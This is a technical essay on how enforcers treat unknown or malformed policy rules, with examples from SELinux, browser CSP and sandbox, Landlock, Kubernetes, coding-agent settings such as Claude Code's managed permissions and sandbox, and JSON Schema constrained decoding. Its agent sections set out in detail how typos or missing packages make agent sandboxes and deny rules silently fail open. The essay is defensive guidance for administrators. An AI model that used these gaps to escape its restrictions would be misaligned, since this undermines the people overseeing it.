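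This kind of skew lasts because `allow` lets kernel developers add classes before policies define them. When one developer asked whether a new class meant rebuilding all the SELinux packages, Smalley, in *SECURITY*, replied that the policy would ultimately have to change, but that under `allow` the kernel would permit the operation in the meantime. The policy change can take a long time. Smalley, in *Updating security classes and access vectors in Fedora policy?*, noted that Fedora's policy lacked the `watch` permissions and a class for performance monitoring, and that neither Fedora nor the reference policy, on which many distributions base theirs, had yet added the kernel's `lockdown` class. As a result, parts of the SELinux test suite did not run on Fedora by default.

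An update meant to fix version skew can fail to do so. Smalley warned that removing or renaming obsolete classes could break policy modules that users had installed themselves. The policy rebuild would then fail during the update, leaving the old policy in place.

Programs outside the kernel took longer to follow the setting. Some, such as the message service dbus-daemon, use a shared library to match their own permissions to the policy's. Until 2019, the library's matching function failed if a name was missing from the policy, regardless of the setting. Smalley (2019) changed the function in *libselinux* to follow the setting. For about eleven years before that, the same policy could produce `allow` in the kernel and an error in a program running on top of it.

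Developers also have to distinguish the two directions of skew. After an old Fedora system logged complaints about an "unrecognized class", Smalley (2008), in *selinux*, changed the kernel to report an error when it does not recognize a class, and to handle a class that the policy does not define as an ordinary denial. Documentation can confuse the two cases. *Policy Configuration Statements*, part of the manual for an SELinux policy language, explains `(handleunknown allow)` as allowing unknown permissions to be present in the policy, but the setting is for permissions that are absent from the policy.

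### Two browser mechanisms

Browsers usually have the opposite problem, a rule too new for the browser to recognize. A website sends the same rules to everyone and cannot control which browser version each visitor uses. If browsers refused to show any page with an unfamiliar rule, each new rule would lock out everybody who had not updated. Under browser standards, browsers therefore skip rules they do not recognize, and the effect of skipping a rule depends on how each mechanism is built.

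Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that a site sends with a page to limit what the page may load and do. The World Wide Web Consortium publishes its specification. Suppose a bank sends this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'self'; frame-ancestor 'none'
```

Suppose a bank wants to stop other sites from embedding its page in a frame, where they could trick a customer into clicking a hidden button. Its Content Security Policy header should contain the directive `frame-ancestors`, but a programmer types `frame-ancestor`. The browser doesn't recognize that name, so it skips the directive and applies the rest of the header, which leaves any site able to embed the page. Browsers typically print a message in the developer console, where a programmer who has it open can see it, but the customer sees a normal page.

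Some misspelt directives have a fallback. CSP uses `default-src` for most kinds of content that have no directive of their own. If a site sends `default-src 'none'` and misspells `script-src`, the browser blocks all scripts, the page breaks, and somebody fixes the header. If the site sends `default-src 'self'` and misspells `object-src 'none'`, plug-in content from the site's own server gets through, and probably nobody notices. `frame-ancestors` has no fallback, so misspelling it always removes the restriction.

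Errors in a directive's value tend to fail closed, because values grant permissions. In `script-src 'self'`, the value permits scripts from the site's own server. If the author types `'slef'` instead, the browser finds no valid source and blocks every script. A typing mistake in a header can therefore remove a restriction if it is in the directive's name, or a permission if it is in the value.

The HTML Standard takes a more uniform approach with the `sandbox` attribute of an iframe, the element that embeds one page in another. The attribute on its own imposes a full set of restrictions, and each word in its value lifts one of them:

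```html
<iframe src="widget.html" sandbox="allow-scripts allow-forms"></iframe>
```

If a developer writes `allow-script` instead of `allow-scripts` in an iframe's `sandbox` attribute, the browser ignores the unknown word and the embedded page cannot run scripts. An old browser also ignores words that were added after its release. Ignoring a word can only withhold a permission, so the browser does not have to work out what the word means. This protection does not extend to the attribute's name. If the name is misspelled as `sandbx`, the browser ignores it like any other unknown attribute, and the embedded page runs without a sandbox.

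The same design causes trouble when the browser is newer than the page, as in the SELinux case. Sandboxed frames could start downloads for years, until browser makers blocked these downloads unless the page's author had added a new keyword, `allow-downloads`. Pages written before the keyword existed could not contain it, so those that relied on such downloads stopped working, though their authors had made no mistake. HTML's default here is equivalent to SELinux's `deny`.

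CSP also shows how authors can use skipping to their advantage. The third version of CSP added `'strict-dynamic'`, which trusts scripts that an already trusted script loads. A site can combine it with older values:

```
script-src 'nonce-r4nd0m' 'strict-dynamic' https: 'unsafe-inline'
```

A nonce is a random value that the server puts in the header and on each script it approves. Newer browsers must ignore the looser values when they find the stricter ones.

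| Browser supports | Scripts that may run |
|---|---|
| CSP 1 | Any script in the page itself, and any script loaded over HTTPS |
| CSP 2 | Scripts in the page that carry the nonce, and any script loaded over HTTPS |
| CSP 3 | Scripts that carry the nonce, and scripts that those scripts load |

Each browser applies the strictest rule it can, and the page still loads for every visitor. The author has to know in advance what each generation of browser will skip, and can know this only because the specification defines it. The site's owner must also accept that visitors with the oldest browsers get little protection. A site with valuable data might do better to turn those browsers away.

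### How a program finds out what Landlock supports

A program can query its kernel to find out which features it supports, whereas a website cannot reliably inspect a visitor's browser. Landlock, which lets a program restrict itself, is designed around such queries. Programs usually apply the restrictions just before opening an untrusted file or starting code that the user does not fully trust. Kernel developers have extended Landlock in numbered versions. The first, in 2021, covered file access, the third added controls on truncation (cutting a file short), and the fourth added controls on TCP connections.

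A program first requests the version number. It then gives the kernel a list of "handled" actions, which the kernel will deny unless a later rule grants them for a particular directory or network port. Actions that are not on the list stay unrestricted. If the list contains an action the kernel does not know, the kernel returns an error. A program that wants to run on older kernels has to remove the action itself:

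```c
abi = landlock_create_ruleset(NULL, 0,
                              LANDLOCK_CREATE_RULESET_VERSION);
if (abi < 3)
    ruleset.handled_access_fs &= ~LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_TRUNCATE;
```

The kernel rejects a directive it does not understand, and the program's developer decides whether to retry with a weaker policy. Any loss of protection is then at least explicit in the code. With the line above, a process on a version 2 kernel that has read-only access to a directory cannot write new text into a file there, but it can still cut the file to zero length if the file's ordinary permissions allow it.

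If the kernel doesn't support every Landlock restriction a program requests, the program can either apply the supported ones (best effort) or stop (hard requirement). The kernel's documentation recommends best effort, because developers rarely know which kernel their users have and partial protection is better than none. This is sound advice for a document viewer, which people would open with or without Landlock. It is weaker for programs that people are willing to run only because they are sandboxed, such as an AI agent that executes commands. OpenShell lets whoever writes the agent's policy choose between the two approaches with the settings `best_effort` and `hard_requirement`.

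Landlock's Rust library lets a developer either ignore restrictions the kernel doesn't support or refuse to start the program. After applying the restrictions, it reports whether the kernel enforces them fully, partially or not at all. The developer can use this report to respond in other ways, such as opening files but disabling the feature that runs macros.

An older kernel can also be stricter than a newer one. Version 1 of Landlock always blocks moving a file from one directory to another inside the sandbox. Version 2 added a permission for this that a program can grant. A program that depends on such moves works under Landlock on a new kernel but fails on an old one, where its developer may have to drop the sandbox to keep it working.

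### Kubernetes and the limits of a syntax check

Kubernetes users describe what they want in files and send them to a central API server. The server stores the result, and other components try to bring it about. The following lines belong to the description of a pod, a group of one or more containers that run together:

```yaml
securityContext:
  allowPrivilegeEscalaton: false
```

The correct name is `allowPrivilegeEscalation`. Setting it to false turns on the same Linux protection as `noNewPrivileges` in a container file. What happens to the misspelt line depends on the field validation setting that comes with the request:

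| Setting | Response to the unknown field |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Drops it, stores the rest and reports nothing |
| Warn | Drops it, stores the rest and returns a warning |
| Strict | Refuses the request and lists the unknown fields |

Under Ignore and Warn, the pod starts without the protection. The stored copy omits the misspelt line, so an administrator who inspects the pod later cannot see what the author intended. Warn is the server's default, but `kubectl`, the standard command-line tool, requests Strict unless the user chooses otherwise. These defaults are sensible because an automated client written for another version of Kubernetes might have nobody to correct its requests. But that client may also send a restriction that the server is too old to support, and the server would then drop it.

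Strict validation catches the spelling mistake because the server has a list of the fields valid in its own version, but other components may be older. Kubernetes supports machines whose local agent, the kubelet, is up to three minor releases behind the server, so a new field can pass Strict validation and then reach a kubelet that has no code for it.

A NetworkPolicy shows a larger gap. This is a Kubernetes object that limits which network connections pods may make or receive. The following one selects every pod with the label `app: agent` and permits no outgoing connections:

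```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-no-egress
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: agent
  policyTypes: ["Egress"]
```

Every name and value in the file is correct, so the server accepts it under Strict, stores it, and lists it among the cluster's policies. But blocking network traffic requires a network plug-in, which the cluster's administrator chooses separately, and some plug-ins connect pods without enforcing policies. The Kubernetes documentation warns that a NetworkPolicy has no effect without a component that implements it. In a cluster without one, the agent can still connect to any address it could reach before the policy was added.

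Unlike the misspelt field, the NetworkPolicy is a recognised directive that the cluster cannot enforce. No improvement to the syntax check would find the problem, because the file contains no error and works in a cluster with a different plug-in. The server would need information about what the other components can do to detect it. The policy's author is likely to be falsely assured, since the policy has passed the strictest check available and is visible in the cluster.

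A plug-in may also enforce only part of a policy. NetworkPolicy rules allow traffic, and a rule can open a range of ports by giving a first port and an `endPort`. If the plug-in does not support `endPort`, the rule opens only the first port. A program that needs the others fails, and its owner investigates. If the plug-in ignores the entire policy, applications keep running with no restrictions, because Kubernetes lets pods connect freely until a policy selects them.

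Kubernetes 1.24 introduced an experimental status field in which a plug-in could report that it did not support part of a policy, but the developers later removed it. The field could not have helped in the worst case, a cluster without an enforcing plug-in, because nothing there would fill it in. An administrator can test whether the policy is in force by starting a pod with the label `app: agent` and trying to connect from it to an outside address that a pod without the label can reach. If the connection succeeds, the policy is not in force.

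## Settings files that restrict coding agents

Kubernetes can store a network policy that no component enforces. In contrast, the program that reads a coding agent's settings file is usually the one that applies its rules, so it can detect which lines it failed to read and often identify what they were for. Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's machine. According to its documentation from late 2026, how it handles a faulty setting depends on who wrote the file and what the faulty line controls.

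### Who writes the settings

Anthropic describes four kinds of settings, all in JSON. User settings apply to every project on one developer's machine. Shared project settings are stored in the project folder and reach the team once someone commits them with the code. Local settings apply to one developer in one project. Managed settings come from the organization's administrator, who can install a file on each machine, use device-management software, or deliver the settings from Anthropic's servers.

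When two sources set the same key, managed settings take precedence, followed by command-line options, local settings, shared project settings and user settings. For most lists, however, Claude Code combines the entries from every source, so a developer can add permissions to the organization's list. An administrator can prevent this by turning on `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules in all other settings files.

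Claude Code's permission rules come in three lists. An `allow` rule lets the agent use a tool without approval, a `deny` rule blocks the tool, and an `ask` rule requires the user's confirmation. Claude Code checks `deny` first, then `ask`, then `allow`. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces these rules, whereas written instructions only influence what the model tries to do.

### Broken files and malformed rules

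Settings files are strict JSON, so a comment or a trailing comma makes the whole file invalid. The table shows what happens when a file is invalid. In the table, an unattended run is one that was started with the `-p` option and so shows no dialogs.

| Fault | User, project or local file, interactive session | The same file, unattended run | Managed settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON | Offers to repair the file, exit, or continue without the broken settings | Skips the file and continues | Refuses to start |
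| One malformed permission rule | Warns, skips the rule, keeps the rest | Skips the rule, keeps the rest | Warns, skips the rule, keeps the rest |
| A value the program does not accept | Offers the same three choices | Skips the broken file or value and continues | Drops the value or substitutes a strict one |

Suppose a team's shared settings file denies reads of a `secrets` directory, and somebody leaves a trailing comma in it. The next developer to open an interactive session sees the error and can fix it quickly. A nightly job skips the file and runs without the restriction. It also loses the file's grants, but keeps any in the user's settings. Running `claude doctor` lists what Claude Code dropped, but somebody has to run it. The nightly job needs the restriction more than the interactive session does, because nobody is watching it.

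A rule can also be well formed and match nothing. The tool shown on screen as "Stop Task" is actually named `TaskStop`, so a `deny` rule for `Stop Task` has no effect. Claude Code warns at startup when a `deny` or `ask` rule names an unknown tool, but it exempts names that contain an underscore. This exempts every tool from an MCP server (an outside program that supplies extra tools), because those names all begin with `mcp__`. The exemption is understandable if Claude Code can't yet know which tools a server will offer, but a misspelt restriction on such a tool gets no warning from this check.

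Anthropic has added warnings for other ineffective rules. Since 14 July 2026, for example, Claude Code has shown a startup warning for rules that attach a file path to the `Write` tool, with an instruction to use `Edit` instead.

### What managed settings do with a fault

Anthropic's Claude Code will not start if a managed file isn't valid JSON, even when another administrator source delivers a valid policy. It shows an error naming the faulty source. This applies to unattended runs as well. An administrator who deploys a file with a stray comma to the whole company will therefore stop everyone's agent. That is a serious disruption, but the program cannot determine which restrictions the file contained, and the administrator will hear about the problem quickly.

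Claude Code is more lenient in some related cases. It treats an empty file as a valid policy with no rules, and a missing file is not an error. If the operating system denies Claude Code access to the file and no other administrator source supplies a policy, sessions start without one. An administrator could cause this by making the file readable only by root. The policy would then not apply on any machine, even though the file was in the right directory. Claude Code reports the failure in `claude doctor` and on its `/status` screen, and unattended runs print it. Anthropic advises checking `/status` on one machine before deploying the file to the rest.

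When a policy from Anthropic's servers fails to arrive, Claude Code normally uses the last copy it fetched, according to Anthropic's *server managed settings*. If the machine has no copy, Claude Code starts without the server's policy and shows a warning in interactive sessions, but settings installed on the machine still apply. The administrator can set `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh` to make Claude Code exit instead. If a new policy arrives but every setting in it is invalid and none has a strict fallback value, Claude Code leaves the stored copy unchanged. A running SELinux machine likewise keeps its old policy when it rejects a new one.

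When a settings file parses, Claude Code skips only the entries it can't use, such as a malformed permission rule, and reports each one. Interactive sessions show a dialog at startup, and unattended runs print a summary.

Locks are settings with a single restrictive value. If the administrator gives `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` a value that Claude Code can't read, the program treats it as `true` until somebody fixes it. For `skipDangerousModePermissionPrompt`, the restrictive value is presumably `false`, because the setting removes a confirmation dialog. Claude Code accepts a quoted `"true"` or `"false"` as the Boolean the author evidently meant, and warns that the quotes should be removed. A `null` removes the key.

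This partly solves the problem of unknown rules. The container runtime that encountered `noNewPrivilege` could not determine whether the name referred to a restriction. Claude Code recognises the restriction's name and fails only on its value, so its developers can decide in advance whether each restriction should fail open or closed.

A list of restrictions has no strict value of this kind, because a program that can't read the list doesn't know what to forbid. While Claude Code can't read the `deny` or `ask` list at all, it instead withholds the grants next to that list, namely the `allow` list and `additionalDirectories` (which gives the agent access to more folders). It reports each withheld grant and the list responsible.

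When one `deny` rule is malformed but the rest of the list is readable, Claude Code skips that rule and keeps the grants. For example, a policy might allow every tool from a GitHub server and deny the one that merges code. If the `deny` rule is malformed, the grant covers the merge tool too. Claude Code is stricter in `autoMode`, the settings for a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. There, one invalid entry in either of the two lists of things to block suspends the `allow` list and the description of trusted systems. This stricter approach would suit permission rules too, although a single typo would then remove many grants.

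The sandbox, which limits the files and network domains that shell commands can reach, has similar rules. An unreadable Boolean takes the stricter value, so `enabled` becomes `true` and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` becomes `false`. One invalid entry in `deniedDomains` suspends `allowedDomains`. One invalid entry in either list of forbidden paths suspends the lists of permitted paths for both reading and writing.

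An administrator who would rather reject a faulty policy outright can do so only with a helper, a program named in managed settings that computes the policy when Claude Code starts. If the helper's output still has an invalid value after Claude Code has skipped the individual entries it can repair, Claude Code fails to start.

### What earlier versions did

Claude Code has used strict values for locks and handled fields in the `permissions` block separately since version 2.1.282, and it has handled fields in the `sandbox` block separately since 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's release notes, both versions came out between 30 June and 30 October 2026. The documentation implies that before 2.1.282, Claude Code dropped an unreadable lock and could drop a whole `permissions` block over one fault.

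The sandbox case was worse. Before version 2.1.283, one invalid value outside the `credentials` section made Claude Code drop every sandbox field except `credentials`, including `enabled`. Because the sandbox is off by default, a mistake in one list of domains could turn it off for every developer who had not turned it on in their own settings.

Claude Code had a smaller version of the same fault in how it handled plugin marketplaces, the catalogues from which developers install add-ons. Before version 2.1.277, a single invalid entry in the list of blocked marketplaces caused it to drop the whole list. Discarding settings that fail validation can therefore remove valid restrictions too, if the program discards the whole list instead of only the invalid entry.

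### Settings that do not fall back to a strict value

Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points. An administrator can use one to run an audit script after every file edit. Setting `disableAllHooks` to `true` turns hooks off. If Claude Code treated an invalid value as `true`, it would also unload the hooks that the managed settings deploy. It therefore ignores invalid values and shows a warning, even for a quoted `"true"`. This reason is convincing because hooks often perform required tasks, and the apparently strict value would stop the audit log as well as block unwanted commands.

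Claude Code also drops an invalid value for `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, the setting that stops a session from starting when the sandbox is unavailable. Anthropic's reason is that one unreadable value should not keep a whole organization's sessions from starting. This reason is weaker, because reading the value as `true` would stop sessions only on machines where the sandbox can't start and commands would otherwise run without one. Dropping the value does protect a company with many Windows machines, which don't support the sandbox natively, from losing the agent on all of them because of one typo.

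An administrator can also set `requiredMinimumVersion` and `requiredMaximumVersion`, and Claude Code will refuse to start outside that range. Invalid values for these settings "fail open by design". Anthropic gives no reason, but a plausible one is that there is no natural strict value to fall back on, since a high enough minimum would lock everybody out. But the minimum version also keeps out older clients that handle mistakes in other settings badly, so an invalid value can let those clients run.

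### One faulty file, line by line

An administrator who is used to formats that accept `yes` as a Boolean might write this managed file:

```json
{
  "allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly": "yes",
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)"],
    "deny": "Read(./.env)"
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": "true",
    "failIfUnavailable": "yes",
    "network": {
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org"],
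      "deniedDomains": ["uploads.example.com", 42]
    }
  }
}
```

The file is valid JSON, so Claude Code starts. The `deny` rule should be inside a list, and the number 42 is not a domain. Under the documented rules, version 2.1.283 or later would treat the file as follows:

| Setting | What Claude Code does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly` | Reads `"yes"` as `true` | Developers' own permission rules no longer count |
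| `deny` | Cannot read the list | The ban on reading `.env` is lost |
| `allow` | Withholds it | The `npm` scripts lose their standing approval |
| `enabled` | Reads `"true"` as `true` | The sandbox is on |
| `failIfUnavailable` | Drops `"yes"` | Commands run unsandboxed if the sandbox cannot start |
| `deniedDomains` | Drops 42, keeps the domain | The ban on `uploads.example.com` holds |
| `allowedDomains` | Withholds it | The package registry loses its standing approval |

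Most of this behavior is cautious. In an ordinary interactive session, the developer gets a permission prompt for a script that used to run without one, and another when a command tries to reach the package registry. Someone will probably ask the administrator about the prompts the same day.

Even with the `allow` list suspended, the agent can read the `.env` file, which often holds passwords and keys, without a prompt. According to Anthropic's settings reference, Claude Code's default permission mode lets the agent read files in the project without approval, so this access never needed an `allow` rule. The startup dialog is the only sign that anything changed.

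If Claude Code cannot read the list of actions that a settings file forbids, and responds by withholding the actions that the file grants, the agent can still do anything the program permits by default, including actions the administrator meant to forbid. Withholding the grants works well for network domains, because none are permitted by default. But sandboxed commands can by default read almost the whole computer, including credential files, and an unreadable `denyRead` list leaves that access in place. Suspending grants is therefore a good rule for an enforcer that denies by default, but one with broad default permissions needs a further safeguard, such as blocking all file reads until somebody repairs the list.

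When recent versions of Claude Code can't read the managed `permissions` object as a whole, they stop the agent's file-editing tools from writing outside its working directories.

On a version before 2.1.283, the same file would do much more damage because it would turn the sandbox off. The value `"yes"` for `failIfUnavailable` is enough to make Claude Code drop the sandbox fields, including `enabled`. The administrator had added that line to make sure no command ran without the sandbox.

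### Unknown names and new locks

If the administrator writes `allowManagedPermisionRulesOnly`, with one s missing, the value `true` is valid but Claude Code has no key of that name. Anthropic's documentation on settings and managed settings gives detailed rules for bad values but none for unknown key names. The strict-value rule cannot help because it depends on recognising the name. Claude Code still accepts a retired setting, `keybindingFlavor`, so that files containing it stay valid. This weakly suggests that an unknown name might count as an error, but it doesn't show whether the program would warn, drop the key or do more. An administrator can find out by putting a misspelt key in a test machine's settings file and running `claude doctor`.

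Anthropic publishes a schema, a machine-readable list of the valid keys and values, which many code editors use to underline mistakes as the author types. The web console for administrators also checks settings against it. If valid JSON doesn't match the schema, the console relabels the save button "Update with errors" but still lets the administrator save. Anthropic allows this because the schema can lag behind new releases. A misspelt old restriction and a correctly spelt new one can therefore both produce a warning, and an administrator who has learned to expect false alarms may save the misspelt one.

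A correctly spelt lock raises the same question when the client is older than the lock. On 30 October 2026 Anthropic released `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which stops the agent's file-editing tools from changing files outside its working directories. The documentation states that the lock requires version 2.1.314, but not what an older client does when it finds the lock in a managed file. The documentation does describe how older clients handle some new values of existing keys. For example, an administrator can set a multiplier so that cost reports match the organization's contract. Clients older than 2.1.271 warn about any multiplier over 1 and skip it, but still apply the rest of the setting. If older clients treat an unknown lock similarly, they will run without enforcing it.

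The administrator can avoid depending on the answer by setting `requiredMinimumVersion` to 2.1.314. This works like a must-understand marker for the whole file, because a client too old for the new lock will not start. Like `crit`, the must-understand marker in signed tokens, it has no effect on software that has no code for it. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026) dates the setting to version 2.1.163, released on 4 June 2026, so it cannot block clients older than that. The same release fixed a bug that sometimes kept an organization's permission rules from applying, which is another reason to remove older clients by other means. The setting also acts only at startup, so a session left open for weeks keeps running on the old version.

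### When the sandbox cannot start

A sandbox setting may be correct and still have no effect. Claude Code's sandbox uses a built-in feature on macOS, but on Linux it needs two extra packages, bubblewrap and socat. If either is missing, or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Sandboxing* said the program shows a warning when this happens, but the newer version describes the fallback without mentioning a warning.

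With `failIfUnavailable` set to `true`, Claude Code exits if the sandbox fails its startup check. If the sandbox passes the check but then fails to initialise, the session stays open and Claude Code refuses each command that should have run inside the sandbox. Refusing only those commands is a more precise way to fail closed than exiting, because the developer can still use the agent to read and edit code. As an exception, a session that runs on Anthropic's own servers can start even if the check fails. It then shows a warning and does not enforce the organization's file and network rules for the sandbox.

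How much the default matters depends on which approval prompts the user has given up in return for the sandbox. An optional setting, `autoAllowBashIfSandboxed`, lets most sandboxed commands run without a prompt. If the sandbox fails to start, this approval no longer applies and commands go back to the ordinary permission checks. A separate `allow` rule applies with or without the sandbox, so if a developer relied on the sandbox when writing a broad rule for shell commands, the rule still approves them when the sandbox fails to start.

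Anthropic recommends `failIfUnavailable` for organizations that require the sandbox as a security measure. An organization with native Windows machines then has to send the setting only to its Macs and Linux machines, or move its Windows users to WSL2, a Linux environment within Windows. Either option seems better than leaving the setting off for everyone. Anthropic also lists short test commands that a user can ask the agent to run to check that the sandbox blocks what it should. Like the test connection from a Kubernetes pod, these commands test what the machine actually enforces.

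### Stopping only for rules that matter

Deep Agents Code is a coding agent from LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents. Administrators can manage its settings. A fault in certain keys stops the program from launching, and LangChain lists those keys in the program's code. Each one "either grants a privilege" or "draws a containment boundary". They include the approval mode, the shell commands that run without approval, the extra folders from which the agent may load skills, and the model that reviews risky actions. For any other key, the program ignores a value it can't use and moves on to the next source of settings.

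If the program ignored an administrator's unusable value, the user's own command-line option or environment variable would stay in force, and that could be what the administrator meant to forbid. For example, an administrator might try to make the agent ask before each action but make a mistake in the value. If the program ignored that value, a user who had chosen unrestricted mode would keep it. A bad value for a display preference carries no such risk, so there is little reason to stop work over it.

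In this situation, Claude Code would usually substitute a strict value and start. That is less disruptive than stopping, but it requires a value that is clearly the strictest. Some of LangChain's keys have no usable value of this kind. The recursion limit caps how many steps the agent may take, and the strictest number would make the agent useless. No model name is stricter than all the others. Where no sensible substitute exists, stopping is safer, and it would have been reasonable for Claude Code's minimum version setting.

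The key `sandboxes.default` is also a borderline case in LangChain's classification. It selects which sandbox the program uses when the user asks for one, but an administrator could easily read it as requiring a sandbox. LangChain rejects a value that the program cannot apply, and prints a notice when a launch bypasses the sandbox named in the policy. The notice addresses false assurance, because the agent may be running without a sandbox even though the setting is valid and the program is applying it correctly.

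The list can also become outdated. Deep Agents Code checks managed values by looking up each listed key among the program's options, and it skips any key it can't find. If a developer renamed an option without updating the list, the program would stop enforcing that key and report nothing. LangChain has an automated test that catches this by requiring every name on the list to match a real option. An unrecognised name in the enforcer's own code can thus have the same effect as a misspelt rule in a policy.

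### One policy for several agents

Many organizations use more than one coding agent. OpenAI's Codex reads an administrator's rules from `requirements.toml`. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* is a tool that builds settings files for both Codex and Claude Code, with controls for permissions, sandboxing, network access and other areas. The two files have different formats and different programs read them, so an administrator cannot assume that Codex will suspend a grant or substitute a strict value where Claude Code would.

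A rule can also be lost when a policy is translated into an agent's settings format, before it reaches any enforcer. Suppose a company keeps one master policy and a script converts it for each agent. The policy forbids reading `.env`, but one agent's format can only allow or forbid reading a whole folder. The script can leave the rule out, forbid reading the whole folder, or stop with an error. If it leaves the rule out, the resulting file is still valid, so even the strictest validation by the agent won't detect the omission.

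A safe translation may permit less than the master policy but never more. If *A* is the set of actions that the master policy allows and *A′* the set that the translated file allows, the script should guarantee *A′* ⊆ *A*. When the target format lacks the exact rule, the script can narrow a grant or widen a restriction. If neither is possible, or the result would make the agent useless, it should stop and list the rules it could not express. It should treat duties the same way, because a file that omits an audit hook may allow the same actions as the master policy without logging them.

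Claude Code can lose restrictions when it copies permission rules into the sandbox's lists. An `Edit` rule in the `deny` list also becomes a path where sandboxed commands may not write, but on Linux, most wildcards in these rules have no effect on sandboxed commands. A rule can therefore restrict the agent's editing tools without restricting sandboxed commands. The sandbox's configuration screen warns about such rules, and the settings reference advises administrators to list the affected paths or the folder that contains them.

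A translated rule can also be valid but mean something different. In a permission rule for reading or editing files, a path that begins with one slash is relative to the project, or to wherever the settings file anchors it, but in the sandbox's lists the same path starts from the root of the filesystem. If an administrator copies `/secrets` from a project's `deny` rule into `denyRead`, the sandbox blocks a top-level folder that may not exist, and sandboxed commands can still read the project's `secrets` folder. Both entries are valid, so checking names and values will not catch the mistake. A translator has to convert the path as well as the name of the setting, and its developers can test the result by having each agent try to read a dummy file in the forbidden folder.

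## Output schemas for language models

A translated policy can lose a rule before any enforcer reads it, and so can a developer's instructions for the form of a language model's output. Software that receives the output usually needs it in a fixed structure, which the developer describes in JSON Schema, a language of rules for JSON data. A program called an engine converts those rules into limits on what the model can write. Here the engine is the enforcer, and each keyword in the schema is a directive.

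### From a schema to a mask

Suppose a company lets a support agent issue refunds of up to 500 dollars. To pay one, the model has to produce an object that fits this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 500 }
  },
  "required": ["amount"]
}
```

A model writes in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, a bracket or a few digits. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. In constrained decoding, the engine first works out which tokens could still lead to a valid object, a set called the mask, and sets the probability of all the others to zero. After the software adds the chosen token to the text, the engine computes a new mask. This repeats until the software picks the token that ends the output.

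To enforce the limits on `amount`, an engine can turn them into a pattern for the digits, such as `0|[1-9][0-9]?|[1-4][0-9][0-9]|500`. If the text so far is `{"amount": 50`, the mask treats some possible next tokens as follows:

| Next token | Resulting amount | Engine enforces `maximum` | Engine ignores `maximum` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `}` | 50 | Allowed | Allowed |
| `0` | 500 | Allowed | Allowed |
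| `1` | 501 | Blocked | Allowed |
| `00` | 5,000 | Blocked | Allowed |

An engine that doesn't support `maximum`, the schema keyword that sets a number's upper limit, can reject the schema before the model writes anything. Or it can ignore the keyword and use the remaining ones to build the mask that restricts which tokens the model can write. The model will usually still write a number within the limit, so the engine's failure to enforce it may go unnoticed for months.

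Some keywords are much harder to build into a mask than a numeric limit is. `uniqueItems` forbids repeated entries in a list, so the engine would have to compare each new entry with all the earlier ones while the model is still writing it. `oneOf` requires the value to match exactly one of several alternatives, so the engine would have to make sure it matches none of the others.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper et al., 2025) defines two ways an engine can enforce a schema incorrectly. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks any output the schema permits and under-constrained if it allows any output the schema forbids, and it can be both at once.

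An engine that skips a JSON Schema keyword nearly always allows too much, because an empty schema accepts every value and most keywords narrow what it accepts. In HTML's sandbox attribute, by contrast, each word grants a permission, so a browser that skips one can only withhold a permission. JSON Schema has exceptions, such as keywords inside `not`, which inverts the rule it contains. An engine that ignored the limit in `"not": {"maximum": 5}` would reject every value.

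Under the 2020-12 version of the standard, published as JSON Schema (2022), software skips a keyword it does not recognise and collects its value as an annotation, a note that has no effect on whether the data passes. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies the rule to unsupported keywords as well. Software should report them as annotations and "MUST otherwise ignore the keywords". An author can mark a vocabulary, a named group of keywords, as required, but not a single keyword, so requiring `maximum` also means requiring most of the other common restrictions, which belong to the same vocabulary.

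A page on Mintlify, a documentation host, describes a stricter design in which software refuses to evaluate a schema that contains an unrecognised keyword, unless the keyword's name begins with `x-`. This reverses the must-understand marker, because schema authors label the keywords that software may skip. It would also catch a misspelling such as `maximun`, which the 2020-12 rule treats as a harmless note.

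Ignoring keywords does less damage in a validator, which checks finished data and is often one of several checks. Developers use an engine to guarantee that the output will fit the schema, and an engine that ignores keywords can't guarantee that.

### What JSONSchemaBench measured

Geng and colleagues collected about 10,000 schemas from real projects, including function calls, Kubernetes configuration files and the *Washington Post*'s content formats. They tested four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, XGrammar and llama.cpp) and the two built into OpenAI's and Google's services. They counted a schema as accepted if the engine processed it without an error, and as covered if the model then produced output that passed a separate validator.

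Geng and colleagues also ran the four open-source engines on the official JSON Schema test suite, which people normally use to check validators. The suite sorts its tests into 45 categories, mostly one per keyword, and they could use 43 of them. Each test case pairs a schema with examples of valid and invalid data. To pass, an engine had to let through every valid example and block every invalid one. The table counts the categories in which each kind of failure happened at least once.

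| Failure | XGrammar | Guidance | Outlines | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | 3 | 25 | 42 | 37 |
| Over-constrained | 5 | 7 | 16 | 18 |
| Under-constrained | 38 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

XGrammar almost never refused a schema, but it let at least one forbidden value through in 38 categories. Guidance refused schemas in 25 categories and let a forbidden value through in one. These counts are linked, because a schema that fails to compile ends the test case before the engine can allow anything. Outlines let forbidden values through in only 8 categories partly because it refused schemas so often. But refusing more did not make an engine better overall. Guidance passed every test in 13 categories, llama.cpp and XGrammar in one each, and Outlines in none.

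The results on real schemas differ most for GitHub Hard, a set of 1,240 schemas with between 100 and 500 fields each. Per 1,000 schemas, they were:

| Engine | Not accepted | Accepted, output complied | Accepted, no compliant output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 0 | 130 | 870 |
| Guidance | 400 | 410 | 190 |
| llama.cpp | 390 | 390 | 220 |
| Outlines | 530 | 30 | 440 |
| XGrammar | 310 | 280 | 410 |
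| OpenAI | 910 | 90 | 0 |

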